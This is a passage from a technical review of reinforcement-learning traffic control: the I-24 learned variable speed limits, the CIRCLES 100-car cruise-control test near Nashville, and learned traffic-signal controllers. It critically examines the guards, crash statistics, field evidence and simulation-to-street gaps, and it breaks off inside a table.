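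The published formulas for the last guard also differ. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the lower of the two neighbouring limits, while *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the higher. Under the 2024 formula, the sequence 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50, and drivers travelling at 55 mph would meet a limit of 30. Neither paper mentions the difference, which may be a misprint. The team has released its code, so an outside engineer can check which version runs.

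SmartWay CS, the traffic management centre's own software, is separate from the learned system and does a final check of every proposed limit against the constraints before posting it. This check should catch the 20 mph drop. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many limits SmartWay CS has rejected, or what a sign shows after a rejection.

### From recorded commands to live signs

Before the launch, the policy ran open loop on live radar data from I-24 while the old rules still controlled the signs. A revised version of *MARVEL* reports a run on data from 8 January 2024, in which the policy lowered the limits smoothly ahead of the morning's stop-and-go waves. It also responded to a queue caused by a crash at about 9:10, although its training had included no crashes. When the open-loop runs showed unwanted behaviour, the team revised the mask and guards and repeated the test.

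Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sequence for every software release. Developers first debug a new version with live data. The version then spends about a month in a test environment at Vanderbilt, where the team watches its output on live traffic. For acceptance testing, the team connects the software to the current SmartWay CS and goes through a checklist of required responses. The version controls the signs only after these steps, while a copy runs at Vanderbilt so that the team can spot disruptions quickly. Sixteen releases had gone through this process by December 2024. Some of them changed the speed-limit algorithm itself, so the operating record covers more than one version of the controller.

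A month of testing would include about 95 unexpected traffic jams, based on the 546 the team counted in the 172 days from 1 January to 20 June 2024. If a version handled all 95 correctly, the formula for failure-free trials would give 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than about one in 32. Because the test is open-loop, it cannot measure how drivers respond to the new limits.

The 2024 paper also measures the gap between simulated and real traffic. The team drew ten sets of 1,000 observations from the simulator and ten from real rush hours, and calculated how far apart the sets were. Real days differed more from the simulation than from one another. One known cause is that the training data arrived once a minute and the real data every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust to the gap because the guards rarely override it. That is weak evidence, because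 a speed limit can satisfy all four rules and still be a poor choice for the traffic.

### How much the policy decides

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made about 34 million decisions. The table shows how often the policy's choice went to the sign unchanged and how often each guard replaced it.

| Signs and period | Policy's choice stands | Speed matching | Local maximum | Isolated limit |
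|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, westbound | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All signs, eastbound | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Without special maximums, westbound | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Without special maximums, eastbound | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Without special maximums, westbound morning peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Without special maximums, eastbound afternoon peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

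Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 98%" leaves out the signs with a special maximum speed (the 2024 paper counts ten). Excluding them is fair because the policy does not know the local maximum and picks 70 mph whenever the road is clear, so the guard overrides it for hours even though there is no danger.

The 98% measures how often the policy obeyed the rules, and it includes every quiet night, when almost any controller would post 70. The peak hours are more informative. In the eastbound peak, the guards replaced more than one choice in eight, or about 470 an hour across 29 ordinary signs that each needed 120 decisions an hour. The figures also count every masked choice as the policy's own, so nobody outside the project can tell how often the mask changed the outcome. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a post on a site for researchers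 in cyber-physical systems, describes the 98% as "98% effectiveness", but a policy that always obeyed the rules could still fail to warn anyone.

### Response times and correct warnings

The team measured how long the signs took to respond to each of the 546 unexpected jams. The learned policy took less than a minute on average, though some of that data came from open-loop running before the launch, and the old rules took 2.15 minutes. The traffic management centre's own reports, available for 337 of the jams, came more than nine minutes after the start on average. The comparison with the old rules matters more, because the signs respond to any slowdown, while a report requires somebody to notice an incident and record it. At the traffic flow used in training, responding 1.6 minutes sooner means that about 200 more vehicles meet a lowered limit. Some staff at the centre now treat an unexpected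 drop in the limits as a sign of an incident and check the cameras nearby.

The researchers tested the warnings using data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, collected by I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles over about four miles of the road. They reconstructed the journeys of virtual cars from this data, and whenever a car fell below 30 mph between two signs, they checked whether the sign it had just passed showed 30. The learned policy gave this warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the old rules, which were run open loop on the same data. False warnings, in which a sign showed 30 but the car never slowed to 40 mph or less, made up 1.6% of the policy's warnings and 1.7% of those from the rules.

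This is the best evidence that the learned policy improves on the rules, because both controllers were tested on the same mornings with the same radar input. The policy left about 11% of slowdowns without a full warning, compared with about 26% for the rules. Much of the remaining error comes from the sensors. When the team replaced the policy's radar data with camera data, its rate of correct warnings rose to 94.0%. When they scored the policy against the radar data it had used for its decisions, the rate was 98.0%. That is nearly ten points too high, but a developer who had only the controller's own sensors would have believed it was accurate.

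### The crash figures

Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2025 paper that the system has reduced the crash rate by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes, those that result from an earlier crash, by 50%. The figures come from comparing the year before the variable limits went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. For the year before, when no signs were working, the team ran old radar data through the algorithm to find which signs would have been active, that is, showing a limit below their maximum.

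| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near an active sign | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Near an inactive sign | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% does not appear in the results, but adding the 14% fall and the 12% rise gives that figure. The reasoning seems to be that crashes near inactive signs show what would have happened anyway. On that assumption, the correct calculation is to divide 15.8/18.4 by 26.5/23.6, which gives a fall of about 24%. Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

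Zhang and colleagues argue that crashes would have increased without the signs, as they did on nearby roads, but they give no figures for those roads. The constant total could also mean that safety did not change, and that some crashes moved from the active column to the inactive one because the old radar data made more places look congested than the new data. The 14% fall, from about 221 crashes in one year to 190 in the next, could also be chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight if the crash rate had not changed. The fall in secondary crashes is too large to attribute to chance.

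None of these figures compares the learned policy with the old rules. In the year after the launch, the old rules controlled the signs for about 262 days and the learned policy for the last 104, and the team pooled the two periods to have enough crashes to analyse. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor, but omits the condition that a sign was active.

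### Later evaluations

Castro and Barbour (2025) repeat the figures of 14% and 50% in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, the state's final report on its federal grant. They also compare January 2021 to June 2023 with the following 18 months, and find 7% fewer primary crashes and 10% fewer rear-end collisions in the later period. The learned policy ran for just over half of those 18 months.

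A separate University of Tennessee evaluation, Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), found that rear-end crashes fell by 14.0% and secondary crashes by 13.8% after the variable limits and lane-control signs were introduced. Both results support the claim that the signs help, since rear-end crashes are the kind that an early warning ought to prevent. But the fall in secondary crashes is about a quarter of the 50% that Zhang and colleagues found. The two teams may count secondary crashes differently, and Gu and Han warn that nobody has fully reconciled the several databases that hold crash records for the road. The signs were also only one of several changes to the corridor, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) summary of this evaluation lists longer ramps, emergency pull-offs and upgraded traffic signals among the others.

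Gu and Han also found that, since the variable limits were introduced, peak congestion has started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to the system's cautious settings. That fits the simulations, in which every form of control made queues longer, although the distance driven also rose by 10% westbound and 3% eastbound. Average travel times got worse in the first financial year and improved in the second, 2024–25. Gu and Han believe that drivers were getting used to the signs. The learned policy may also explain the improvement, since the rules ran for most of the first year and the policy ran throughout the second, and queues in the simulations were shorter under the policy than under the rules. Nobody has published a test that separates the two explanations.

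Speed limits might reduce congestion if the traffic management centre allowed them to differ more from the speed of traffic. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) applies a traffic model to 5.6 km of the same corridor on eight congested days. In the model, the best possible speed limits would have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5%. Zhang and colleagues accept that the speed-matching rule prevents designs meant to dissolve stop-and-go waves. The centre has in effect given up this possible reduction in delay so that drivers can understand the limits.

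Gu and Han also expect the benefits to shrink if commuters learn that they can ignore the limits without a penalty. They recommend targeted police or automated enforcement during congestion, and continued monitoring of the road's performance. They found that outside consultants and contractors hold much of the operating data, which makes independent evaluation difficult. A direct comparison of crashes under the rules and under the learned policy would need those data.

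## One hundred cars with learned cruise control in rush-hour traffic

The learned speed limits on I-24 warn drivers about stop-and-go waves, but they have to stay close to the speed of traffic, so they can do little to dissolve the waves. An earlier experiment on the same road tried to dissolve them using cars in the traffic. From 14 to 18 November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of four American universities (UC Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden), sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the RL policy that adjusted the cruise control of the fleet's Nissan Rogues. They count 100 Rogues on the last day but also mention a group of Toyotas with a different controller, so slightly fewer than 100 cars may have run the policy.

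### How a wave grows and how one car can shrink it

A stop-and-go wave can form without a crash or roadworks. When a driver in dense traffic slows slightly, the next driver reacts a moment later, with less room, and so brakes a little harder. If each driver's speed drops by 10% more than that of the car ahead, a 1 mph dip in traffic moving at 30 mph becomes a full stop after about 36 cars. The slow patch moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave it at the front.

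A car that lets its gap shrink when the car ahead slows, instead of braking at once, passes on a smaller dip in speed. If one car in 25 is controlled this way, the 24 ordinary drivers behind it, each enlarging the remaining dip by 10%, multiply it by almost ten (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). The controlled car therefore has to remove about 90% of the dip to stop the wave from growing, though removing less still delays the growth.

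Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea on a circular track, where 21 people drove until stop-and-go waves formed. According to Jang and colleagues, one controlled car then cut the variance in speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. None of the three controllers was learned, since two followed hand-written rules and the third was a person following instructions. The track had only one lane, so nobody could cut in.

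### What the policy observes and controls

Early versions of the CIRCLES policy set the car's acceleration directly and used the speed and distance of the car ahead. The field version only changes the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a chosen gap. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, explain that some manufacturers' cars accept torque or acceleration commands, while others accept only new cruise-control settings. Because the field version changes only these settings and does not use data on the car ahead, the team could equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

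The policy receives:

- the car's own speed, its recent accelerations and its present cruise-control settings;
- a yes-or-no signal for whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead;
- a target speed and a recommended maximum gap from the Speed Planner, a program on a central server.

Below 60 mph the policy also receives the target speeds 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead, and the last ten actual and requested speeds. It sets the cruise control's maximum speed and one of three minimum gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. To open a larger gap, it sets a speed below that of the car ahead, but it doesn't know how large the gap has become. The history of requested speeds probably helps it detect a car ahead, since a car that stays below its set speed must be following something.

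CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* lists smoothing waves and getting more vehicles through bottlenecks as the experiment's two aims. The planner relies on traffic speeds from the data company INRIX, which averages them over all lanes of stretches 500 to 800 metres long and delivers them about three minutes late. Waves typically move backwards at 10 to 12 mph, or 800 metres to a kilometre in three minutes. By the time data on a wave 500 metres ahead reach the policy, the car may already have driven through it.

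### Training on recorded drives

To build the simulator, researchers drove an instrumented car along 14.5 km of I-24 and recorded its speed, acceleration and gap to the car ahead. In training, a lead vehicle replays one of these recordings in a single lane, followed by the RL car and 24 simulated human drivers. These drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, as in Islam and Li's work, but with settings that make waves grow in slow traffic. This setup runs much faster than simulating the whole motorway, and the lead vehicle reproduces waves recorded in real traffic.

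The reward for each step is

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃E − c₄P

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v\* the planner's target speed, and E the average fuel use of the car and the drivers behind it. P is 1 if the gap is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise. The first penalty is for comfort. Throughput has no term of its own and enters only through the target speed. The fuel model is deliberately smooth, because an exact model of one car's gearbox would reward unsteady speeds that suit only that car.

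The team reached this formula after four earlier ones. The first had only penalties, for fuel use and strong acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties. Adding a point per step and a penalty for gaps outside the permitted range did not stop the crashes. They stopped with the third version, which included the fuel used by the whole line of vehicles and covered a longer time horizon. But the resulting policy kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version penalised long gaps. None of the five formulas has a specific term for crashes.

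The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the policy directly, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of each action. It runs the policy in simulation, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training the acceleration version took about six hours on 90 processors. Each simulated drive lasted 50 seconds, so a jam that takes several minutes to build could not affect the reward.

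The team then compared candidates in three kinds of simulated traffic, with the candidate controlling one car in 25. The table gives the results with one of the two versions of the Speed Planner. The hand-written controller is one of six variants the team tested.

| Traffic and controller | Fuel economy (mpg) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, human drivers only | 33.6 | 525 | 11.6 |
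| Bottleneck, hand-written controller | 35.0 | 594 | 12.1 |
| Bottleneck, deployed policy | 34.6 | 602 | 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave, human drivers only | 37.9 | 2,039 | 40.1 |
| Stop-and-go wave, hand-written controller | 42.5 | 2,063 | 39.8 |
| Stop-and-go wave, deployed policy | 46.0 | 2,073 | 39.3 |
| Free flow, human drivers only | 36.9 | 2,136 | 71.9 |
| Free flow, hand-written controller | 43.1 | 2,248 | 63.6 |
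| Free flow, low-speed policy alone | 49.2 | 2,187 | 52.1 |
| Free flow, deployed policy | 36.8 | 2,171 | 72.1 |

The policy was better than the hand-written rules in the wave but slightly worse on fuel in the bottleneck. A policy trained by imitation learning to copy a hand-written controller also saved energy in simulation, but the team did not deploy it.

On an empty road, the low-speed neural network saved fuel by driving at 52 mph, which would have made each controlled car a moving obstacle, so the team added a second network for speeds above 60 mph. In the free-flow rows, the deployed policy, which combines the two, has exactly the same results as the high-speed network alone. This suggests that the low-speed network never took over in that test. The test therefore could not show what happens if a slow lorry holds the car below 60 mph and then moves aside. The low-speed network would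 be controlling the car, and it might keep the car too slow for the high-speed network to take over.

### The layers between the policy and the brakes

The acceleration version had two guards in simulation. One braked at 3 m/s² whenever the gap fell below

h = 6 × [(1 + 4/30)v + 1 − u]

where v is the car's speed and u the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. The formula overstates the car's own speed so that it demands some gap even when both cars travel equally fast. At 30 m/s (67 mph) it demands 30 metres, or one second. This would not prevent a crash in an emergency. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², it would stop within 56 metres, while the controlled car would need 150 and would have only 86. Jang and colleagues write that this guard was there to improve training and that cars on the road have many other failsafes.

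The other guard forced the car to accelerate if the gap grew too large. Jang and colleagues describe the limit as 120 metres or six seconds, but their formula uses whichever is larger. At 30 mph, six seconds is 80 metres, so the gap could reach 120 metres, or nearly nine seconds, before the guard took effect.

The field version has a different guard. Software in the car first limits the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. When that average is 15 mph or less, the first limit allows at most 20 mph and the second at least 20, so the request is always exactly 20 mph, whatever the policy chooses. In the slowest part of a wave, the policy therefore controls only the gap setting. Because the request never falls below 20 mph, the policy also cannot stop the car on a clear road, as the RL-controlled car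 did on the simulated on-ramp. Jang and colleagues describe no separate mechanism in the field version for closing a gap that is too large.

The factory cruise control then accelerates or brakes using its own measurement of the car ahead. The policy can request a higher speed, but it cannot make the cruise control ignore a vehicle in front. Jang and colleagues rely on these stock safety functions to protect the people in the car. This is a sensible way to limit collisions, because the functions have a long record in ordinary use. But that record comes from drivers who change their settings occasionally, so it is weaker evidence of safety when a computer keeps changing them. Factory cruise control can also amplify traffic waves by itself.

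The last layer was the driver, who steered, watched the road and could brake at any time.

### Smaller tests, permissions and a week of faults

Before the main test, the team ran four RL-controlled cars on I-24 and replayed their recorded drives in simulation. Jang and colleagues conclude that the gap between simulation and reality was small. A replay can show that the simulated car behaves like the real one, but it shows little about how commuters react to the car. The team also checked that the software in the Rogue gave the same outputs as the original network, then found many bugs in test drives. It left the details of most of its safety checks to later papers.

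The test raised fewer legal questions than a driverless one would have, because every car had a human driver. The United States has no federal approval step for driver-assistance features, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* names Nissan North America and the Tennessee Department of Transportation as partners. Jang and colleagues mention no permit, outside safety assessor or ethics review, although American universities normally require an ethics review for research on volunteers. Of the 702 people who responded to the call for drivers, the team cleared 308 and trained 170 in person. Ameli, McQuade and colleagues simulated the planned routes in advance to make the live experiment safe (*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test*, 2024).

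During the test week, a few trial cars ran each new version of the software before the main fleet received it.

| Day | Main fleet | Trial cars with the policy | Faults that the team recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on factory cruise control | 5 | Cruise control slow to respond; no valid target speeds; set speed of 59 mph at a full stop; unreliable check of direction |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 | None listed |
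| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the policy | 10 | Some eastbound positions identified as westbound; server down for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the policy | 10 | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 cars with the policy | None | None listed |

The direction check mattered because the policy was meant to act only on westbound cars, which faced the morning congestion. Its first version tested whether the car's latitude was rising, and GPS noise could make the check fail when the car was stopped in a queue. The set speed of 59 mph at a full stop was more worrying because the Rogue could have accelerated hard if no car was in front. With a car in front, the factory cruise control would still have held it back. The next day's software put new limits on the speeds the policy could request.

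The cars drove 22,752 miles that week. Even if none of them crashed, the formula for failure-free trials would support only the claim that they crash less than once per 7,600 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so that week's driving could not show that the policy was as safe as a human driver.

### What the cameras recorded near the controlled cars

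The cameras of I-24 MOTION recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. The average track covered only 311 metres, so the system could not measure a commuter's fuel use over a whole trip. The bigger problem was that nobody knew how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues therefore took the data for 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday and grouped vehicles by distance behind the nearest active controlled car.

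Speed, variation in speed and fuel use were all lower for vehicles close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance from it. Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary and give no percentage for energy saved on the road. Their 9% gain in fuel economy comes from simulation, as does the saving of more than 15% that Lichtlé and colleagues report for the acceleration version.

The distance measure is biased because cars bunch together in slow traffic, which also brings the nearest controlled car closer. If one car in 25 is controlled and drivers keep a gap of 1.5 seconds, there is a controlled car about every 290 metres at 10 mph and every 1,130 metres at 60 mph. Vehicles close behind a controlled car are therefore more likely to be in slow traffic, whether or not the policy has any effect.

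Slow traffic also distorts the fuel result, because Jang and colleagues measured how fast vehicles burned fuel at each instant, not how much they used per mile. In their simulations, human drivers in the bottleneck burn about a third as much fuel per hour as those in the stop-and-go wave, but 13% more per mile. Vehicles near the controlled cars could therefore burn fuel at a lower rate without using less per mile.

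Another comparison partly avoids the problem by including only vehicles below 23 m/s (51 mph), for one hour on Friday. Jang and colleagues measured the spread of speeds and accelerations using the determinant of their covariance matrix. It was 10.23 up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres behind. The determinant was therefore 29% lower nearer the car, and the area the data cover was 16% smaller. This is the best sign from the road that the cars damped waves, but it comes from a single hour, and traffic density still varies below 51 mph.

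Jang and colleagues also compare Friday with Monday and Tuesday, and find less variation in speed on Friday. But they had written that comparisons between days did not seem viable, because traffic differs so much from day to day and Tuesday had bad weather. A stronger design would keep the whole fleet on the road and switch all the cars between the policy and factory cruise control at random times over several weeks. Traffic, weather and the position of the cars would then differ between the two conditions only by chance.

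### Longer gaps and the cars that fill them

A car needs a lot of room to absorb a traffic wave. Suppose traffic alternates between 20 seconds at 34 mph and 20 seconds at 11 mph. A car that holds a steady 22 mph falls about 100 metres behind the traffic ahead during each fast phase and catches up during each slow one. The gap also protects against collisions by giving the car more time to react.

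The longer gap takes up road space, however. At 30 mph, an ordinary car with a gap of 20 metres takes up about 25 metres of lane. If one car in 25 keeps 60 metres instead, the average rises to 26.6 metres and the lane carries 6% fewer vehicles at the same speed. Drivers in the next lane can recover that loss by moving into the gap. But a car that cuts in halfway leaves the controlled car a gap of only about 27 metres. The controlled car must then slow down to rebuild its gap, which sends a new dip in speed back through the traffic.

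In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, most waves disappeared when one car in ten was controlled. With one in 25, fewer disappeared, and fewer still when other vehicles could change lanes. Throughput fell as the controlled cars opened larger gaps, and it was highest when human drivers filled those gaps. In the team's later comparison of controllers, the deployed policy raised throughput in all three kinds of traffic. The two studies used different policies and scenarios, and Jang and colleagues report no throughput measurements from the road that could resolve the difference.

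The collision side of the trade-off is even less certain. The training simulator had no lane changes. Lichtlé and colleagues added them only for evaluation and placed each new vehicle at a safe distance, so their simulation could not produce a dangerous cut-in. Jang and colleagues do not report how often commuters cut in front of the controlled cars or how hard those cars then braked, though the camera data might contain this information.

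### Work since the test

The journal *IEEE Control Systems* published a set of articles on the experiment in February 2025, including *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, which is intended as a guide to running large tests in live traffic. In a later simulation study, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a policy drives the third car in a line while the lead car replays speeds from US government driving cycles. The simulation varies the car's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip so that the policy can adapt to vehicles it was not trained on. The policy commands the throttle and brakes directly, without the factory cruise control in between, so on a real road it would need a safeguard of its own.

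Since the CIRCLES test, Zhang and colleagues have put speed limits set by a learned controller into service on I-24. These limits act on the same traffic waves, so anyone repeating the test there now would also have to account for them.

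## Learned control of traffic signals

Traffic signals control drivers more directly than speed signs or cruise control do, because they decide who may move. Researchers have trained RL controllers for signals for about two decades, almost always in simulation. In *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, a Carnegie Mellon report for the U.S. Department of Transportation, Fang and Sadeh write that to their knowledge nobody has deployed one. However, the British company VivaCity had already put an RL controller into operation in Greater Manchester in early 2020. Documented street trials remain rare, while simulation papers number in the hundreds.

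Fang and Sadeh cite a review of 160 papers on learned signal control. Of these, 62% used synthetic road networks and traffic, 67% named no source for the data the controller would need, and only one included pedestrians. Papers with "real-world" in the title can still report simulated results. The controller in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) cut delay by 4.9% to 19.9% in a simulated corridor calibrated with data from Coral Gables, Florida.

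Road authorities must answer for every crash and complaint at a real junction, while researchers can cause thousands of jams in simulation without needing permission. Fang and Sadeh argue that authorities will not trust a learned controller unless they are assured that it follows safety rules and their engineers can audit its decisions. The controller must also work with worn detectors, unreliable communications and old roadside hardware.

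### Phases, lost time and rewards

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. The usual American layout has eight numbered phases in two rings, and the controller runs one phase from each ring at a time. A barrier in the sequence prevents main-road and side-road phases from running together. Every green lasts at least a minimum time. A clearance interval follows, with a yellow light and then a moment of red on all approaches so that the last vehicles can leave. The policy usually chooses the next phase or the length of the current one, and it cannot reverse a decision to end a phase once the yellow has begun.

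Each phase change wastes a few seconds in which hardly anyone crosses. If a cycle lasts C seconds and wastes L of them, traffic can use a share 1 − L/C of the time. In *A Fusion Approach of Reinforcement Learning and Traffic Engineering*, Yamamoto and Izawa consider a junction that needs 74% of its capacity, and their figures imply that L is about 12 seconds. The cycle must then last at least 12/(1 − 0.74), or about 46 seconds. A policy that completed all the phases in 40 seconds would leave only 70% of the time for traffic, and queues would grow for as long as demand stayed that high, even if every phase change were legal.

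In the review that Fang and Sadeh cite, 30% of the papers use a reward for short queues, 13% for low delay, 9% for short waits and 4% for throughput. Another common reward is based on pressure, which is the number of vehicles waiting to make a movement minus the number already on the road it leads to. If 12 cars are waiting to go straight into a street that holds 10, the pressure is 2. If 6 are waiting to turn into an empty street, the pressure is 6, so the turn gets the green light. Pressure therefore discourages sending cars into a full street, which is how gridlock starts. But it doesn't help a lone driver on a side road, where the pressure stays at 1 however long the wait.

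### What the cabinet enforces

The policy normally sends its request to an ordinary signal controller in a roadside cabinet. The controller enforces the minimum green and the clearance interval with its own timers, so a request to switch early has no effect until the minimum green has passed.

The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, which manufacturers call a malfunction management unit. It checks the signals sent to the lamps against a list of movements that may run together. Econolite's *Traffic Cabinet Components and Accessories* (2021) describes units that check up to 16 signal channels for conflicting signals and faulty voltages. If the monitor finds a fault, it overrides the controller. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* then requires all-red flash, which drivers treat as a stop sign on every approach, so a fault that might have caused a collision causes congestion instead.

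The monitor is in effect a runtime guard in separate hardware, so conflicting greens are one of the few hazards in this field that tests of the policy hardly need to cover.

The monitor does not catch every dangerous sequence. In a yellow trap, a driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic sees the light go yellow, assumes that the oncoming drivers also have yellow, and turns in front of cars that still have green. This can happen without two conflicting greens. The US patent *Systems and Methods for Detecting Yellow Trap Sequences* proposes a monitor that recognises the sequence. A policy that can choose phases in any order could produce the trap at a junction that allows such turns, unless engineers forbid the sequence in advance.

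Most of the remaining risks come from signals that are legal but badly timed. Cars can enter on green, find no room to leave, and block the cross street. Drivers on a side road or pedestrians at a crossing can wait through one main-road phase after another. Erratic timing can also lead drivers to run red lights, which no device in the signal cabinet can prevent. Yamamoto and Izawa warn that a learned policy may cut a 60-second green to 3 seconds, or give 60 seconds to a turn that needs 3. They add that very long cycles irritate drivers into ignoring signals, which is why most cycles in Japan stay within 180 seconds.

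Yamamoto and Izawa, of the Japanese company OMRON, therefore gave each phase a minimum and maximum length based on its share of traffic. At the middle of three simulated junctions, the main-road green had to last between 19 and 69 seconds. These limits cut average delay from 116 to 95 seconds per car, probably because they removed extreme choices that the policy had learned by mistake. Rules that forced neighbouring signals to synchronise brought no improvement.

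### Limits on green time and skipped phases

Constrained RL can also teach such limits during training. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, propose a method called MAPPO-LCE, in which one agent controls each junction. They define three limits:

- GreenTime: no light stays green longer than a set time.
- PhaseSkip: the controller passes over no phase more than a set number of times in a row.
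- GreenSkip: the same rule for each individual light.

The reward counts moving and waiting vehicles, and the cost is the share of lights or phases that break a limit. Earlier methods adjusted λ, the weight on the cost, using estimates that are unreliable early in training. MAPPO-LCE instead trains a separate network to predict the cost directly.

The skip counters go up only when the phase changes, so a policy that keeps the main road green for ever satisfies both skip limits and violates only GreenTime. A policy that alternates between the main road's through traffic and its turns satisfies GreenTime but never gives the side road a green. Both kinds of limit are therefore needed to bound a light's wait. If no green may exceed T seconds and no light may be skipped more than K times, a light waits at most (K + 1) × T seconds plus clearance time. With T = 60 and K = 3, that is a little over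 four minutes.

In their main experiments, Satheesh and Powell tested one limit at a time on simulated networks of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, 12 in Jinan and 48 in New York. Averaged over the nine combinations of limit and network, their method earned 10% to 13% more reward than three other RL methods. Its throughput was only 4.3% higher and its delay only 2.7% lower than those of the best of the three, IPPO, which trains each junction independently. In Hangzhou under the GreenSkip limit, its throughput was 13.7% lower than IPPO's and its delay 17.9% higher. With all three limits applied together, its reward was just 0.2% above IPPO's, although it broke the limits less often in Jinan and New York.

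The limits are soft, and some violations remained after training. Violations are also averaged over all junctions, so if one of the 48 New York junctions broke a limit on every light, it would add only about 2% to the average. Satheesh and Powell acknowledge that the method cannot correct individual junctions. A safety case would need these limits to be hard rules, which they name as future work. They did not compare the method with the signals that cities use now. Their simulation also keeps right-turn lights on permanently, so pedestrians never have time to cross without turning traffic.

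### Demand that differs from training

Actuated control, in which detectors extend or end a green by fixed rules, is a fairer baseline than fixed timing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a Kuwaiti simulation study, tested a policy that sets greens of 15 to 60 seconds. The policy cut delay by 46% compared with fixed timing and by 34% compared with actuated control.

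Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, used actuated control as their baseline and re-optimised it for each traffic pattern. Their policy runs the full eight-phase layout. Action masking removes any phase that would break the minimum green, clearance or barrier rules, and the reward is the negative of all vehicles' delay. They trained one model on a single pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C, and tested both on patterns not used to train either. The table shows how much each pattern differs from the training patterns, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

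| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Both models beat actuated control on all eight movements, by 11% to 32% |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both beat it on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Three-pattern model clearly better on busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | One-pattern model worse than actuated control on two eastbound movements; three-pattern model better on most |

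Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that the three-pattern model is robust even to highly dissimilar demand. The table supports a weaker claim, because no test pattern differed from that model's training as much as pattern D differed from the other model's. Varied training clearly helps, but a stadium crowd or a closed bridge could produce demand unlike any of the six patterns.

Under pattern D, the three-pattern model also caused slightly more delay than actuated control for two side-road turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which adds up delay over all vehicles, so a turn with few vehicles has little effect on it. This mild form of starvation appeared in a policy that obeyed every signal rule. The simulated junction was hypothetical, had no right turns, and gave the policy exact vehicle counts.

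### Four gaps between the simulator and the street

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) present the most systematic study of what goes wrong after training. They train policies in one simulator and test them in a second, which stands in for the street, so that they can change one thing at a time. Their benchmark has 33 such changes on ten road networks from the United States, Germany and China.

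| Gap | What differs after training | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy counts, failed detectors, or detection zones of only 10 to 100 metres | Moderate; short detection zones worst |
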